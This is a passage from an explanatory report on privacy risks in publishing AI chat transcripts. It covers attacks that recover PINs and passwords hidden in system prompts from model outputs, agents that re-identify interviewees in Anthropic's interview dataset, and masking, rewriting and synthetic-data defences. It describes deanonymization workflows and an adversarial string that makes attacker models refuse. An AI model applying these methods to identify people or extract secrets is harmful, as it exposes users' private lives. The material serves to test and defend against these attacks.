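In the test described earlier, with four possible PINs or none, one list was usually enough. Finding an unknown PIN among all 10,000 took about 20 lists. Scoring every PIN on every list would mean running the model 200,000 times, so Bhardwaj and colleagues first narrowed the search to about 300 candidates. They also threw out any list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit.

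The attack recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly. The right PIN was among the top five candidates for 36 of the 50 and among the top ten for 42. These last two figures are more worrying if a lock or login page allows several attempts. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of lists. On the 12 PINs used to tune the method, the attack identified none with one to three lists and half with 20.

This attacker needs the weights of the model that wrote the lists and the prompt's wording, or something close to it. Scores from two other small models, Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo-2-7B, were much less accurate on Qwen3-8B's lists. On those two models' own lists, the attack recovered one of six PINs for Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six for OLMo-2-7B.

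Trained decoders are less tied to one model. Fairoze and colleagues found that a decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro also worked on Claude Opus 4.6, though less well than one trained on Opus itself. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* describes attacks that use ordinary requests and a weaker stand-in for the target model, and that succeed up to 80% of the time on models that read both images and text.

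Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried a defence, adding random noise to the scores that determine the probabilities of 22 tokens Qwen3-8B uses to write numbers. The attack recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with noise of standard deviation 2, and none with noise of standard deviation 4.

This pilot doesn't show that the noise works. The runs without noise used 16-bit weights and those with noise used 8-bit weights, so the difference in precision may have affected recovery. With only six PINs, the fall from four recovered to one could also be luck. The noise did modest damage to ordinary text. At the lower setting, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.3 to 8.8 on Wikipedia articles. Adding the same noise to every token raised it to 19.3. But articles are an easy test for noise that targets numbers, and a company would want to know how often the noise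 changes a dose or a price. The noise also has to be added while the model is writing, so it can't protect existing transcripts.

### Do secrecy instructions help?

The two papers' findings on secrecy instructions seem to conflict. Fairoze and colleagues found that more forceful instructions made codes easier to recover from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows how often their decoder got a digit of a two-digit code right. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

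| Instruction in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory file with a note to keep its contents confidential | 4% | 8% | 66% |
| One short line: "Keep it private" | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| The default: don't reveal, hint at or encode the code | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One "hard rule", with the code after it | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| A long formal policy with four obligations | 64% | 62% | 68% |

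Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen3-8B. With the plain instruction "Do not reveal the password", their attack picked the right option out of five 79% of the time. That fell to 60% when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, 50% when it told the model to act as if there were no password, and 44% when it warned of an audit for leaks. Chance is 20%, so the password left a clear trace even with the audit warning.

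The instructions differ partly in what they require. The formal policy bans writing the code, paraphrasing it, encoding it or confirming a guess. A model can obey all of that by avoiding the code, which creates the gap. The first two stricter instructions to Qwen3-8B instead require the numbers to come out as they would without a password, so a model that followed them perfectly would leak nothing.

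The attacks also differ, in that Bhardwaj and colleagues score responses directly with the model, while Fairoze and colleagues use a trained decoder. The decoder was trained only on responses written under the default instruction, so its low scores in the first two rows may partly mean that it had learned the wrong pattern. On Opus 4.6 those scores are below chance, and a decoder trained on the right wording might have done better. This can't explain the rise from 43% to 64% in the last row, since the formal policy was also new to the decoder. However, each figure comes from only ten test codes.

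The models may also start with different biases. Opus 4.6 avoids its code, but Qwen3-8B seems to favour its PIN. It copied the exact PIN into about 2% of its lists of ten even numbers. Three of the four PINs were odd and shouldn't have appeared, and picking even numbers uniformly at random would have put the fourth in about 0.2% of lists. When asked for made-up software identifiers, Qwen3-8B copied the PIN about 56% of the time. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found a similar bias in most of nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters. A forbidden word was usually more likely soon after the instruction forbidding it than after a long stretch of other text, though GPT-OSS-20B was an exception.

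Instructing a model to avoid a secret could reduce leakage by offsetting the secret's influence on its writing, but a stronger instruction could overcorrect and make the secret detectable again. Holtzman and West saw this pattern in GPT-5.4's stories. With no secrecy instruction, the second copy of the model matched the secret word to the right story 99% of the time. When the instruction was not to reveal the word, accuracy fell to 42%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the instruction was to avoid all associations with the word, accuracy fell to 9%, because the story written to avoid the word seemed less related to it than the other story did. An attacker who knew this could reverse every guess and be right 91% of the time.

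This could reconcile the two papers, if Qwen3-8B is on the falling part of the curve and Opus 4.6 is on the rising part. But some of the evidence doesn't fit. Exact copies of the PIN stayed at 2% to 4% of Qwen3-8B's lists under all four instructions, although a weaker pull should have made them rarer. And for stories by Opus 4.6, accuracy was 78% with or without a simple secrecy instruction.

A single experiment could settle most of this by giving the same models both sets of instructions and a version with no secrecy instruction, then training a new decoder for each wording. It would also report how often each model writes the secret and whether that is above or below chance. Outsiders can't run the likelihood attack on Opus 4.6 because Anthropic hasn't published its weights, but they could run both attacks on Qwen3-8B and a much larger open model.

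Until someone does this, a company shouldn't count on a secrecy instruction to make responses safe to publish, or assume that a stricter one is safer. Telling the model to focus on a decoy word doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Holtzman and West tried this with Llama 4, accuracy for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, but the decoy leaked at 71%. On Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, the real secret still leaked, though less than before.

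### Which releases need this test

Most chat logs are poorly suited to the attacks on codes, because each user's prompt usually has only one response, and that response is rarely a list of random numbers. The attacker also has to know which model wrote the response and what form the secret takes. An attacker who knows the secret is a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities to check, but one who knows only that the system prompt contains something confidential can't list the possibilities.

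A product with a password or access code in its system prompt is much more exposed, because all its conversations share that secret and the prompt often tells the model to protect it. The easiest precaution is to change the code before publishing the transcripts, since the old code is then useless to an attacker. For future products, a better precaution is to keep codes out of the prompt. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend separating credentials from whatever the model reads when it writes visible text.

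A company should run the test if its prompts contain data that nobody can change after a leak, such as a diagnosis or, in most cases, a Social Security number. It can replace the secret in the real prompt with random values and have the model respond to requests like those in the release. It then trains a decoder on the responses for some values and tests it on the responses for others, with as many responses per secret as the release contains. The rest of the prompt should stay the same, because its wording and other contents greatly affected the results in the experiments with codes. If the model's weights are public, the company should also use likelihood scoring.

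The cost is modest for short secrets. Fairoze and colleagues paid about $134 for 10,000 practice queries to Opus 4.6, and their two-digit decoders stopped improving after 200 to 400 different codes. The company should also train a decoder on shuffled secrets, to see what score it would get by luck, and try more than one kind of decoder. On Opus 4.6, a decoder that counted digits in the responses to the WildChat prompts did no better than chance, while one that used the responses' meaning was right 61% of the time.

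## Testing whether a transcript can be traced to a named person

Private facts about a user do far more damage once an attacker can link them to a name. Deleting names from a transcript doesn't prevent this, because a rare enough combination of job, place and recent work can identify someone just as well.

### How ordinary details single someone out

Suppose a country has 20,000 vets, and 1,000 of them are the only vet in a small town. Of those 1,000, one in 500 rows competitively and one in ten took over their practice last year. With these illustrative numbers, and assuming the details are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit the whole description is 0.2, so anyone who does fit it is probably the only one. A local news story about a rowing vet would then supply the name.

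This kind of matching used to take skill and patience, but AI agents can now do much of it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave agents two of a person's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 records. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53%, compared with 56% to 60% for the method built for the original attack.

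Agents can also identify people without a list of candidates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than most, so the rate is probably lower for people who try to stay anonymous.

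### The Anthropic Interviewer dataset

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. Claude had interviewed 1,000 people from a mix of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. The participants had agreed to the release, and Anthropic had redacted some details.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists from their interview transcripts. One model picked out the 24 interviews that discussed published work, and an agent then searched the web for matching publications. Li checked the seven strongest matches against the transcripts by hand and accepted six. Some of these were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to those authors, unless the transcript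 also reveals the interviewee's role. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

The rejected match involved a project that was probably still under review. The agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors, and Li expects the interviewee to be easier to identify once the new paper appears. A transcript that passes a test today can therefore fail it next year, even if attackers' tools don't improve.

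Identification could harm these scientists. Some criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills, and others described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. They also revealed details gradually, in answer to follow-up questions. Li said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that people "may not fully realize what they have shared".

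Li reported the problem to Anthropic a day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Under its terms for interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may publish de-identified responses in line with participants' choices.

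The consent answers part of the objection, since participants knew strangers would read their words. It is less clear whether they expected those strangers to learn their names. The interviewer's script for the general workforce included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

Other researchers have since found more matches in the same data. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists, after rejecting two of the agent's 11 answers because the transcripts contradicted them. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and counted 43 matches, or 3.4%. They accepted a match only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs, at least twice with high confidence. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), which tests ways of rewriting the transcripts, started from 53 matches, including cases that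 pointed to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

None of these counts is certain, because outsiders don't know who the interviewees were. Agreement between runs rules out random guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake in all four runs. The agent may also have missed people a better agent would find.

### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews about real people, so they could check the attackers' answers. They started with people who had introduced themselves by name on r/IAmA, a forum where users answer questions about their lives and work. A model extracted facts about each person from web pages the person had linked to, then wrote an interview in which that person discusses using AI at work. Wen and Li removed direct identifiers, such as people's names and the titles of their own books or films.

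About 31% of the extracted facts appeared explicitly in the interviews, and another 22% indirectly. Human judges could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones (49.3% accuracy), but they were judging whether the conversation sounded human, not whether a real interviewee would reveal so much.

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of commercial and open-weight models as attackers. Most could make up to 10 web searches for each interview, with results from r/IAmA blocked. An attack counted as a success if any of the names the model suggested was correct. By that standard, the five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees.

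When a model suggests several names for a transcript, the names will often be wrong, but an attacker can have the model rate its confidence in each one. For the six best configurations, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those labelled "high" or "very high" confidence. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, gave the correct name with that level of confidence for 39% of the interviews. An attacker could run it on a whole file and follow up only the high-confidence names.

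Most failures happened because the model didn't find the right web page. The best configuration retrieved a page containing the person's name for only 53% of interviews. When a model retrieved the name, it identified the person 91% of the time on average.

Blocking web search would not stop these attacks. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training. All three have public weights, so an attacker can run them privately, where no provider can detect or refuse the request.

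These rates are much higher than the 3.4% for the real interviews, but they don't describe ordinary users. The subjects had publicised themselves, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Their interviews also drew on web pages that the attackers could find. However, the 3.4% may understate the risk for the real interviews, because it comes from a stricter count and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini.

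### Which details gave people away

On average, the models confidently gave the correct name for 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li think professors are easier to identify because their institution, research area and publications are easy to search and together fit one person, while many actors share the same film credits. The actors may also have been harder to identify because their interviews contained only about a quarter of the facts extracted about them, compared with 44% for journalists.

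The details that identified people were often ordinary, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period. Almost half of the facts surfaced in the first exchange, where the interviewer asks what the person does. In the real Anthropic interviews, too, the agent's searches often drew on the first exchange. Cutting the opening answer might help, but nobody has tested this, and more than half of the facts would remain.

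### The defences that AgentDoxx tested

Wen and Li tested five ways of editing the text of 143 interviews that at least one of 12 attackers had already identified. This selection is why the success rates without any defence are so high.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average success of 12 attackers | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
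| Mask names, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrase passages that a model marks as risky | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Delete the passages marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The last column matters most because attackers can choose their model. Kimi K3 could still identify 85% of the people after names were masked, a common practice for released chat datasets. An attacker who tried all 12 models might identify more.

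Wen and Li trained a small model to find risky passages, using records of earlier attacks, including the attackers' searches. Deleting those passages worked much better than masking names, but it also removed about six times as much text. A fairer comparison would be with deleting the same amount of text at random. When Wen and Li paraphrased the passages instead of deleting them, this gave no more protection than ordinary name masking with paraphrasing, though it required fewer changes.

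False details lowered the average success rate the most, and no attacker identified the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. This defence relied on a list of true facts about each interviewee, which a company may not have. It also leaves errors in the data that a researcher might mistake for real findings.

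Wen and Li also told the attacking models not to identify anyone. Average success fell to 21.6%, although one configuration still succeeded 58% of the time. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, it had already retrieved the correct one. An AI provider can add such an instruction to its own service, but a company that publishes a file cannot control what attackers tell their models.

### What remains when only the AI's turns are released

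All of these attacks used transcripts that included the person's own words. Nobody appears to have published a re-identification test on the AI's turns alone, so the success rates for a response-only release are unknown.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) discarded the AI's turns and tried to link users' anonymous messages to accounts with earlier conversations. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers in one dataset, and for up to 10% of users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. With the same settings, they also wrongly matched up to 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations on file.

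Rewriting the messages in a uniform, formal style barely reduced the attack's success, which suggests that it relied mostly on what people wrote about. Responses usually cover the same topics, so a company that deletes the messages may still leave much of the identifying evidence in the transcript.

A response can also repeat the identifying details. Suppose a vet tells an AI interviewer, "I've been the only vet on the island since my partner retired last spring. I mostly use AI to read ultrasound scans for a lambing study I'm running with the college." The AI answers, "Running a lambing study with the college while being the island's only vet sounds like a lot to manage. How do you check the AI's reading of a scan?"

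Deleting the vet's message removes the partner's retirement, its date and the vet's writing style. But the AI's turn still shows that the user is the island's only vet, and it still mentions the study and the college's involvement. A web page about the study could be enough to identify the vet.

Interviews are especially likely to leak this way. Wen and Li's interviewer had instructions to acknowledge each answer in one or two sentences before asking the next question. A response to a programming question is less likely to repeat the user's circumstances. But if a user asks for help with a biography or a cover letter, the response may contain nearly everything needed to identify them.

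The closest real evidence comes from *Developing Story*, in which Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) found WildChat conversations where journalists at two news agencies had asked a model to write articles. The researchers searched the agencies' websites for text similar to the model's drafts and matched the conversations to 111 published articles. Typically, about 62% of a draft appeared in the published article in the same order. A reader with only the draft could search for a distinctive sentence and find the article, and possibly the journalist's name.

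This shows that deleting the prompt gives little protection to a user who publishes the response. It doesn't show how many users an attacker could find from responses alone, because Brigham and colleagues first found the conversations by searching the full logs for personal data and place names.

A company could measure how much deleting users' messages protects their identities by running the same attack on full transcripts, on the users' messages alone and on the AI's turns alone. If the AI's turns identify nearly as many people as the full transcripts, deleting the users' messages does little to protect them.

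### Trying to identify users before the release

The UK's data protection regulator suggests testing anonymised data against a "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes such a test. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify users from published research data, and identified nobody. The data consisted of summaries of groups of conversations, so the result is only weak evidence about whole transcripts, but the same design would work for them.

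Under Anthropic's definition, an attack can succeed by narrowing the data to a small group of real people. The more sensitive the subject, the larger the group must be to be acceptable. Twenty possible people might be acceptable for a conversation about swimming, but not for one about ending a relationship.

As with prompt inversion, it takes about 3,000 transcripts without a match to be fairly sure that the true match rate is below 0.1%. The company should test that many randomly chosen transcripts, plus a separate set from people who are easy to find, such as academics and company founders. The random sample would cost $1,500 to $12,000, at $0.50 to $4 per attempt.

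The attacker should be a strong model with web search. As in the earlier tests, it should see all of a user's linked conversations together, and the company should repeat the test with a second model. The company should run the attacking model on its own systems if it can, because sending private transcripts to another provider is itself a disclosure. Web searches also reveal details to the search provider, so the testers need an agreement with that provider covering the searches.

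A person should then check each confident match for details that contradict it as well as details that fit. Wrong matches matter too, since they could attach a stranger's name to someone else's private conversation. A company can often use its account records to confirm or reject a match, but outside researchers don't have those records. Ko and colleagues were able to do a similar check in one test, which used ChatGPT logs from a group of at most 12 people. Their agent identified one person from 30 conversations with names and email addresses masked, and they could confirm that the person belonged to the group.

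As few people as possible should see the confirmed matches, and the company should delete the names once it has recorded which details identified each person. It should withhold those transcripts and look for others with similar identifying details, because testing a sample finds only some of them. Any published account of the test should leave out the names and the evidence that led to them. Wen and Li also withheld their synthetic interviews, because those describe real people.

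If the transcripts are already public, whoever finds a match should tell the publisher privately. Brigham and colleagues did this, and WildChat's creators removed the conversations from the public version.

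## Redacting and rewriting transcripts

If its tests find leaks, a company can edit the transcripts before releasing them. The lightest edit is to mask names and numbers. Heavier edits include generalising details, having a model rewrite the text, and repeating the rewriting until a simulated attacker can't learn anything from it. The heaviest option is to replace the real transcripts with synthetic ones. Heavier changes usually protect users better, but they also remove things an overseer may need to see.

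### One response under each treatment

Suppose a vet called Marta, who takes medicine for high blood pressure, asks a model what to eat after night calls. The response includes unsafe advice about her medicine, which an overseer would want to find. The table shows an invented response and how each treatment might change it.

| Treatment | The response | What a reader can still infer | What an overseer can no longer see |
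|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Dr Lund is right to worry about 162/95, Marta. As the only vet on Skerra you'll eat late, so try lentil soup. If 5 mg of amlodipine makes you dizzy on night calls, take half." | Everything | Nothing is missing |
| Masking | "NAME-1 is right to worry about NUMBER-1, NAME-2. As the only vet on PLACE-1 you'll eat late, so try lentil soup. If NUMBER-2 of amlodipine makes you dizzy on night calls, take half." | The user takes a blood-pressure drug and is a place's only vet; "on" suggests an island | The blood-pressure reading and the dose |
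| Generalising | "Your doctor is right to worry about your blood pressure. In a rural job you'll eat late, so try lentil soup. If your medicine makes you dizzy on night calls, take half." | The user has high blood pressure and a rural job with night calls | Which drug the advice was about |
| One rewrite by a model | "Your doctor's concern about blood pressure makes sense. Quick soups suit late working hours. If your medicine makes you dizzy, a lower dose may help." | The user has high blood pressure and works late | That the model told the user to halve a dose |
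| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | "It makes sense to follow advice about your health. Simple meals suit an irregular schedule. If something you take has side effects, an adjustment may help." | The user has some health concern and irregular hours | That the advice was about a prescription drug |
| Synthetic replacement | "Your nurse is right about cutting down on salt. Make bean stew before a long shift. If your tablets upset your stomach, take them with food." | Little about Marta, unless the generator copied her transcript | Whether any real user received unsafe advice |

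The advice to halve the dose survives masking and generalising, but a single rewrite turns it into a mild suggestion. Masks also show an overseer where something is missing, which rewritten text usually doesn't. The instructions in *RedAct*, the method for hiding company procedures in agent runs, are to drop protected values without any marker and replace specific checks with phrases such as "validated output structure". An overseer reading the result couldn't tell which check the agent ran, or that anyone had edited the text. A company that rewrites transcripts should say so and keep the originals for an auditor to compare.

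### What masking leaves behind

Masking tools typically use fixed patterns to find text such as phone numbers, and a trained model to find names of people and places. These tools can remove too much or too little. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency whose list of usernames to mask accidentally included two common Romanian words. The system masked those words everywhere for eleven days and damaged about 3,000 passages before anyone noticed.

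A more basic objection is that nobody can list in advance what counts as private in ordinary text, because that depends on context. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) concludes that redaction can remove specified items and reduce risk by an unknown amount, but that nobody can claim it preserves privacy.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a person's original record remains after editing. In its test, an attacker knows three facts about a person and wants to learn the rest. A search program picks the edited record that best matches those facts, and a language model then scores how much of the person's original record is still in the edited one. The table gives the results for summaries of WildChat conversations.

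| Treatment | Correct record found | Original information in the record found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 85% |
| Masking with Microsoft's Azure tool | 82% | 74% |
| Generalising passages that a model marks as personal | 82% | 71% |
| One rewrite, then a paraphrase | 74% | 62% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 65% | 54% |
| Synthetic replacement | Does not apply | 17% |

Masking only reduced the score from 85% to 74%. But the attacker's three facts alone scored 35%, so not all of that 74% is new to the attacker. The score measures how much of a record someone can read after finding it. That includes harmless information, which a masking tool is supposed to leave in place and which may make up much of the score.

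The attacker didn't adapt its method to any of the treatments. Xin and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on leakage, since a better attack could find more.

### Recovering the masked words

An attacker can also try to work out what the masks hide. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes a program that does this one mask at a time. It searches a collection of background documents for relevant passages, and a language model then uses those passages and the surrounding text to fill in the masked text. The table shows how often the trained model recovered the exact original.

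| Masked text | No background documents | General background | Collection includes the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 6% | 8% | 80% |
| European court cases | 1% | 11% | 66% |
| Synthetic clinical notes | 18% | 19% | 91% |

The high rates in the last column require the attacker to already have the unmasked document, which can happen with transcripts. The journalists whose WildChat conversations Brigham and colleagues traced had published articles close to the model's drafts, so masks in those drafts would be easy to undo.

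Exact recovery was uncommon without the original, even though the general background for the court cases included three generated articles about each case. Names and other direct identifiers were especially hard to recover. With that background, the trained model got under 1% of them right in the court cases. That model had only 335 million parameters, and a current model might do better. A model with 12 billion parameters mostly did no better at exact recovery, but it had no training or examples for the task.

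The unmasked text seems to matter more than the blanks for identifying people. In a further test, a ranking program chose ten names for each court case from a list of 127. With the masks still in place, the right name was among the ten 28% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Filling in the blanks without background documents raised this only to 32%.

Real values are harder to recover when they are replaced with realistic false ones than with placeholders. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that in 100 attempts on messages to a chatbot, a model recovered 1.53% of the values behind placeholders and none of those behind false values. The gain is small, and using false values means an overseer can't tell which values are real.

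### Redacting the prompt but not the response

A company might mask personal details in the prompts and leave the responses unchanged. Suppose Marta's prompt becomes "NAME-1 says my blood pressure is too high", but the response still begins "Dr Lund is right to worry". A reader can fill in the name and learn that Dr Lund told the user their blood pressure is too high.

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a system that masks text before the model receives it, so the model and the logs get only placeholders. The service can restore the real values for the user afterwards, but would need to keep the restored version out of any release. If a company instead masks a stored prompt months later, the response may still reveal the masked details, because the model wrote it from the original prompt.

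The assistant in *RAGAL* answers questions using a store of past support cases, and it used to copy earlier clients' details into new responses. After the developers masked such details in the store, the assistant wrote general templates instead, and its answers improved. But the masking missed some full names, and a test question later led the assistant to reproduce a technician's name from a stored document.

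Nobody appears to have measured how often a response reveals what a company has masked in the prompt. It is probably common, since ChatGPT usually kept the candidate's name in Priyanshu and colleagues' cover-letter test. In an example from *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, adapted from a real interview, the AI interviewer praises the user's "custom sculptural map pieces from layered paper and clay". Masking only the user's turns would leave that description in place.

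A company should mask the whole transcript as a unit, including any reasoning and tool calls, then search the responses for everything it removed from the prompts. The search should also cover paraphrases, such as "your blood-pressure tablets" for "amlodipine".

### Generalising and rewriting by hand

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can remove implicit cues. They gave 240 US adults short synthetic comments, each of which let a model infer one fact about its writer, such as location or occupation. The participants learned the fact and rewrote the comment to hide it. A model then tried to infer the fact from the new version.

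The participants succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT, which had much the same instructions. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal information from prompts, found something to change in only 78% of the comments. Among those, it hid the fact in 24% when it used placeholders and in 12% when it used vaguer wording. If the unchanged comments still revealed the fact, its overall success rates were about 19% and 9%. Rescriber is meant to remove explicit identifiers, so these rates mainly show that removing identifiers does little to hide cues.

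Vaguer wording often failed to hide private details because the text still contained enough clues to guess them. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married. In a comment about a ghost at the Munich Residenz, ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still guessed Munich. A participant hid the city by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and deleting "ornate".

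Wang and colleagues also compared rewriting strategies in a sample of 124 of the participants' rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most common but worked only 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting details and 67% for generalising them. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures in this sample, so the percentages can be used to compare strategies but overstate how often each one works. The model that made the guesses was given no information about the edits.

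### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A rewriting program can test its own work to find cues that people miss. One model guesses facts about the writer and another edits the text to block those guesses. They repeat this until the guesses become unreliable or they reach a limit.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the editing model more guidance. Its method, TRACE, lists the words that receive the most attention when a model guesses a personal attribute, and adds a step-by-step explanation of the guess. In one example, TRACE changed "a bloke in Montreal" to "a person in a city", and the attacker's guess switched from male to female.

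On real Reddit posts, GPT-4o guessed the writer's attributes correctly 79% of the time before editing, 41% after ordinary repeated rewriting and 30% after TRACE. Some attributes were much easier to hide than others. On synthetic comments, TRACE reduced Llama-2 13B's accuracy from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 51% to 41% for income. For gender, accuracy fell from 79% to 53%, close to chance.

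Yan and colleagues also tried adding a short string of text that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. They found the string by trying random changes and keeping those that made a refusal more likely, which requires access to the model's probabilities. Against two open Llama models, the string alone reduced accuracy from over 50% to less than 2%.

Yan and colleagues then tested the refusal string against attackers who suspected the defence. Cutting up to 64 characters off the end of the text raised accuracy to 27% on one model but only 0.8% on the other. Having GPT-4o remove anything odd raised it to 24% and 34% respectively. A refusal string is therefore poor protection for a published file, because anyone can delete it and a human reader can ignore it. They ran these tests only on the string, so nobody knows how well TRACE's rewriting would work against an attacker who knew about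 it.

### The 53 interviews

These attackers also had no web search, and Wen and Li note that earlier tests of such rewriting methods generally didn't include it either. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, first published in May 2026, used attackers with web search. It took the 53 Anthropic interviews that it had matched to real people and edited them in several ways. Three models then tried to identify the interviewees.

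The paper's own method, AURA, works in three steps:

1. A model with web search tries to identify the interviewee. AURA turns the evidence it used into a list of categories to protect, such as research area or software tools, and adds eight standard ones, including age, location and occupation.
2. One model guesses these attributes and another edits the text to block the guesses, for up to five rounds. AURA compares the result with the original to find which passages changed.
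3. A model writes four sets of replacements for those passages only. AURA rejects sets that are still too specific, picks the one that leaks least, and uses the amount of lost content to break ties.

To measure usable content, the researchers listed 340 facts about who the interviewees were and 732 about how they used AI. They then paired the two kinds of fact within each interview, for example "health services researcher" with a preference for giving AI tasks that are easy to check. A pair survives only if a model can recover both facts from the edited text. For one interview, the share that survives is

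(profile facts recovered / profile facts) × (AI-use facts recovered / AI-use facts)

The last column of the table gives the share of all 4,758 pairs that survived. The other columns show how many of the 53 interviewees each attacker could still identify.

| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Usable content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with Microsoft's Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
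| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Ordinary repeated rewriting, eight standard categories | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1, eight standard categories | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1, full list | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-27B, full list | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, full list | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

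The detailed prompt asked for small, local edits that generalise identifying details. It kept almost all the content but gave little more protection than masking. The short prompt, which asked the model only to remove sensitive information while keeping the insight, gave better protection. However, human judges found false information in half of the passages they checked from that version, compared with 31% for the detailed prompt, 19% for ordinary repeated rewriting and 13% for AURA. All of these figures except AURA's come from only 16 passages each.

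AURA protected people better mainly because it used a longer list of categories. With only the eight standard categories, it protected people about as well as ordinary repeated rewriting but kept more of the content. A company could therefore improve an existing rewriting tool by running a web-search attack first and telling the tool which details the attacker used.

Most of the lost content was about who the interviewees were. The Qwen3.5-35B-A3B version kept 97.5% of the facts about how people used AI, but only 75% of the facts about the people themselves. These rates may not apply to safety reviews, which depend on other details. For instance, the test wouldn't have penalised a method that hid the dose in Marta's response.

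The paper also tested a method that replaces words at random under a formal privacy guarantee. At the strictest setting, the attackers identified nobody, but no usable content remained.

With only 53 interviews, seven identifications are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 6% and 25%. The comparison also leaves out unedited interviews, so these attackers might have missed some of the same people even without the editing.

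The attackers saw only the edited text and had no information about the treatment. An attacker who knew that AURA is meant to generalise details without inventing any could treat most of the remaining statements as true and search for narrower versions of each vague phrase. A company can test for this by giving its attacking agent a description of the treatment and some pairs of original and edited passages.

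### Replacing transcripts with synthetic ones

A company can also train a model on its real transcripts and publish new ones that the model writes. Xin and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a small, early language model. On WildChat, the attack gained nothing on average, because the synthetic record that the attacker found scored 17%, while the attacker's three facts scored 35% by themselves.

The score was much worse, at 48%, for a set of patient descriptions from medical exam questions. For these, the model had received each patient's exam question and answer as a guide, which tied every synthetic record to a real one. Synthetic text isn't automatically private, and even a low average could hide a few transcripts that the model had copied closely. Differential privacy can limit such copying.

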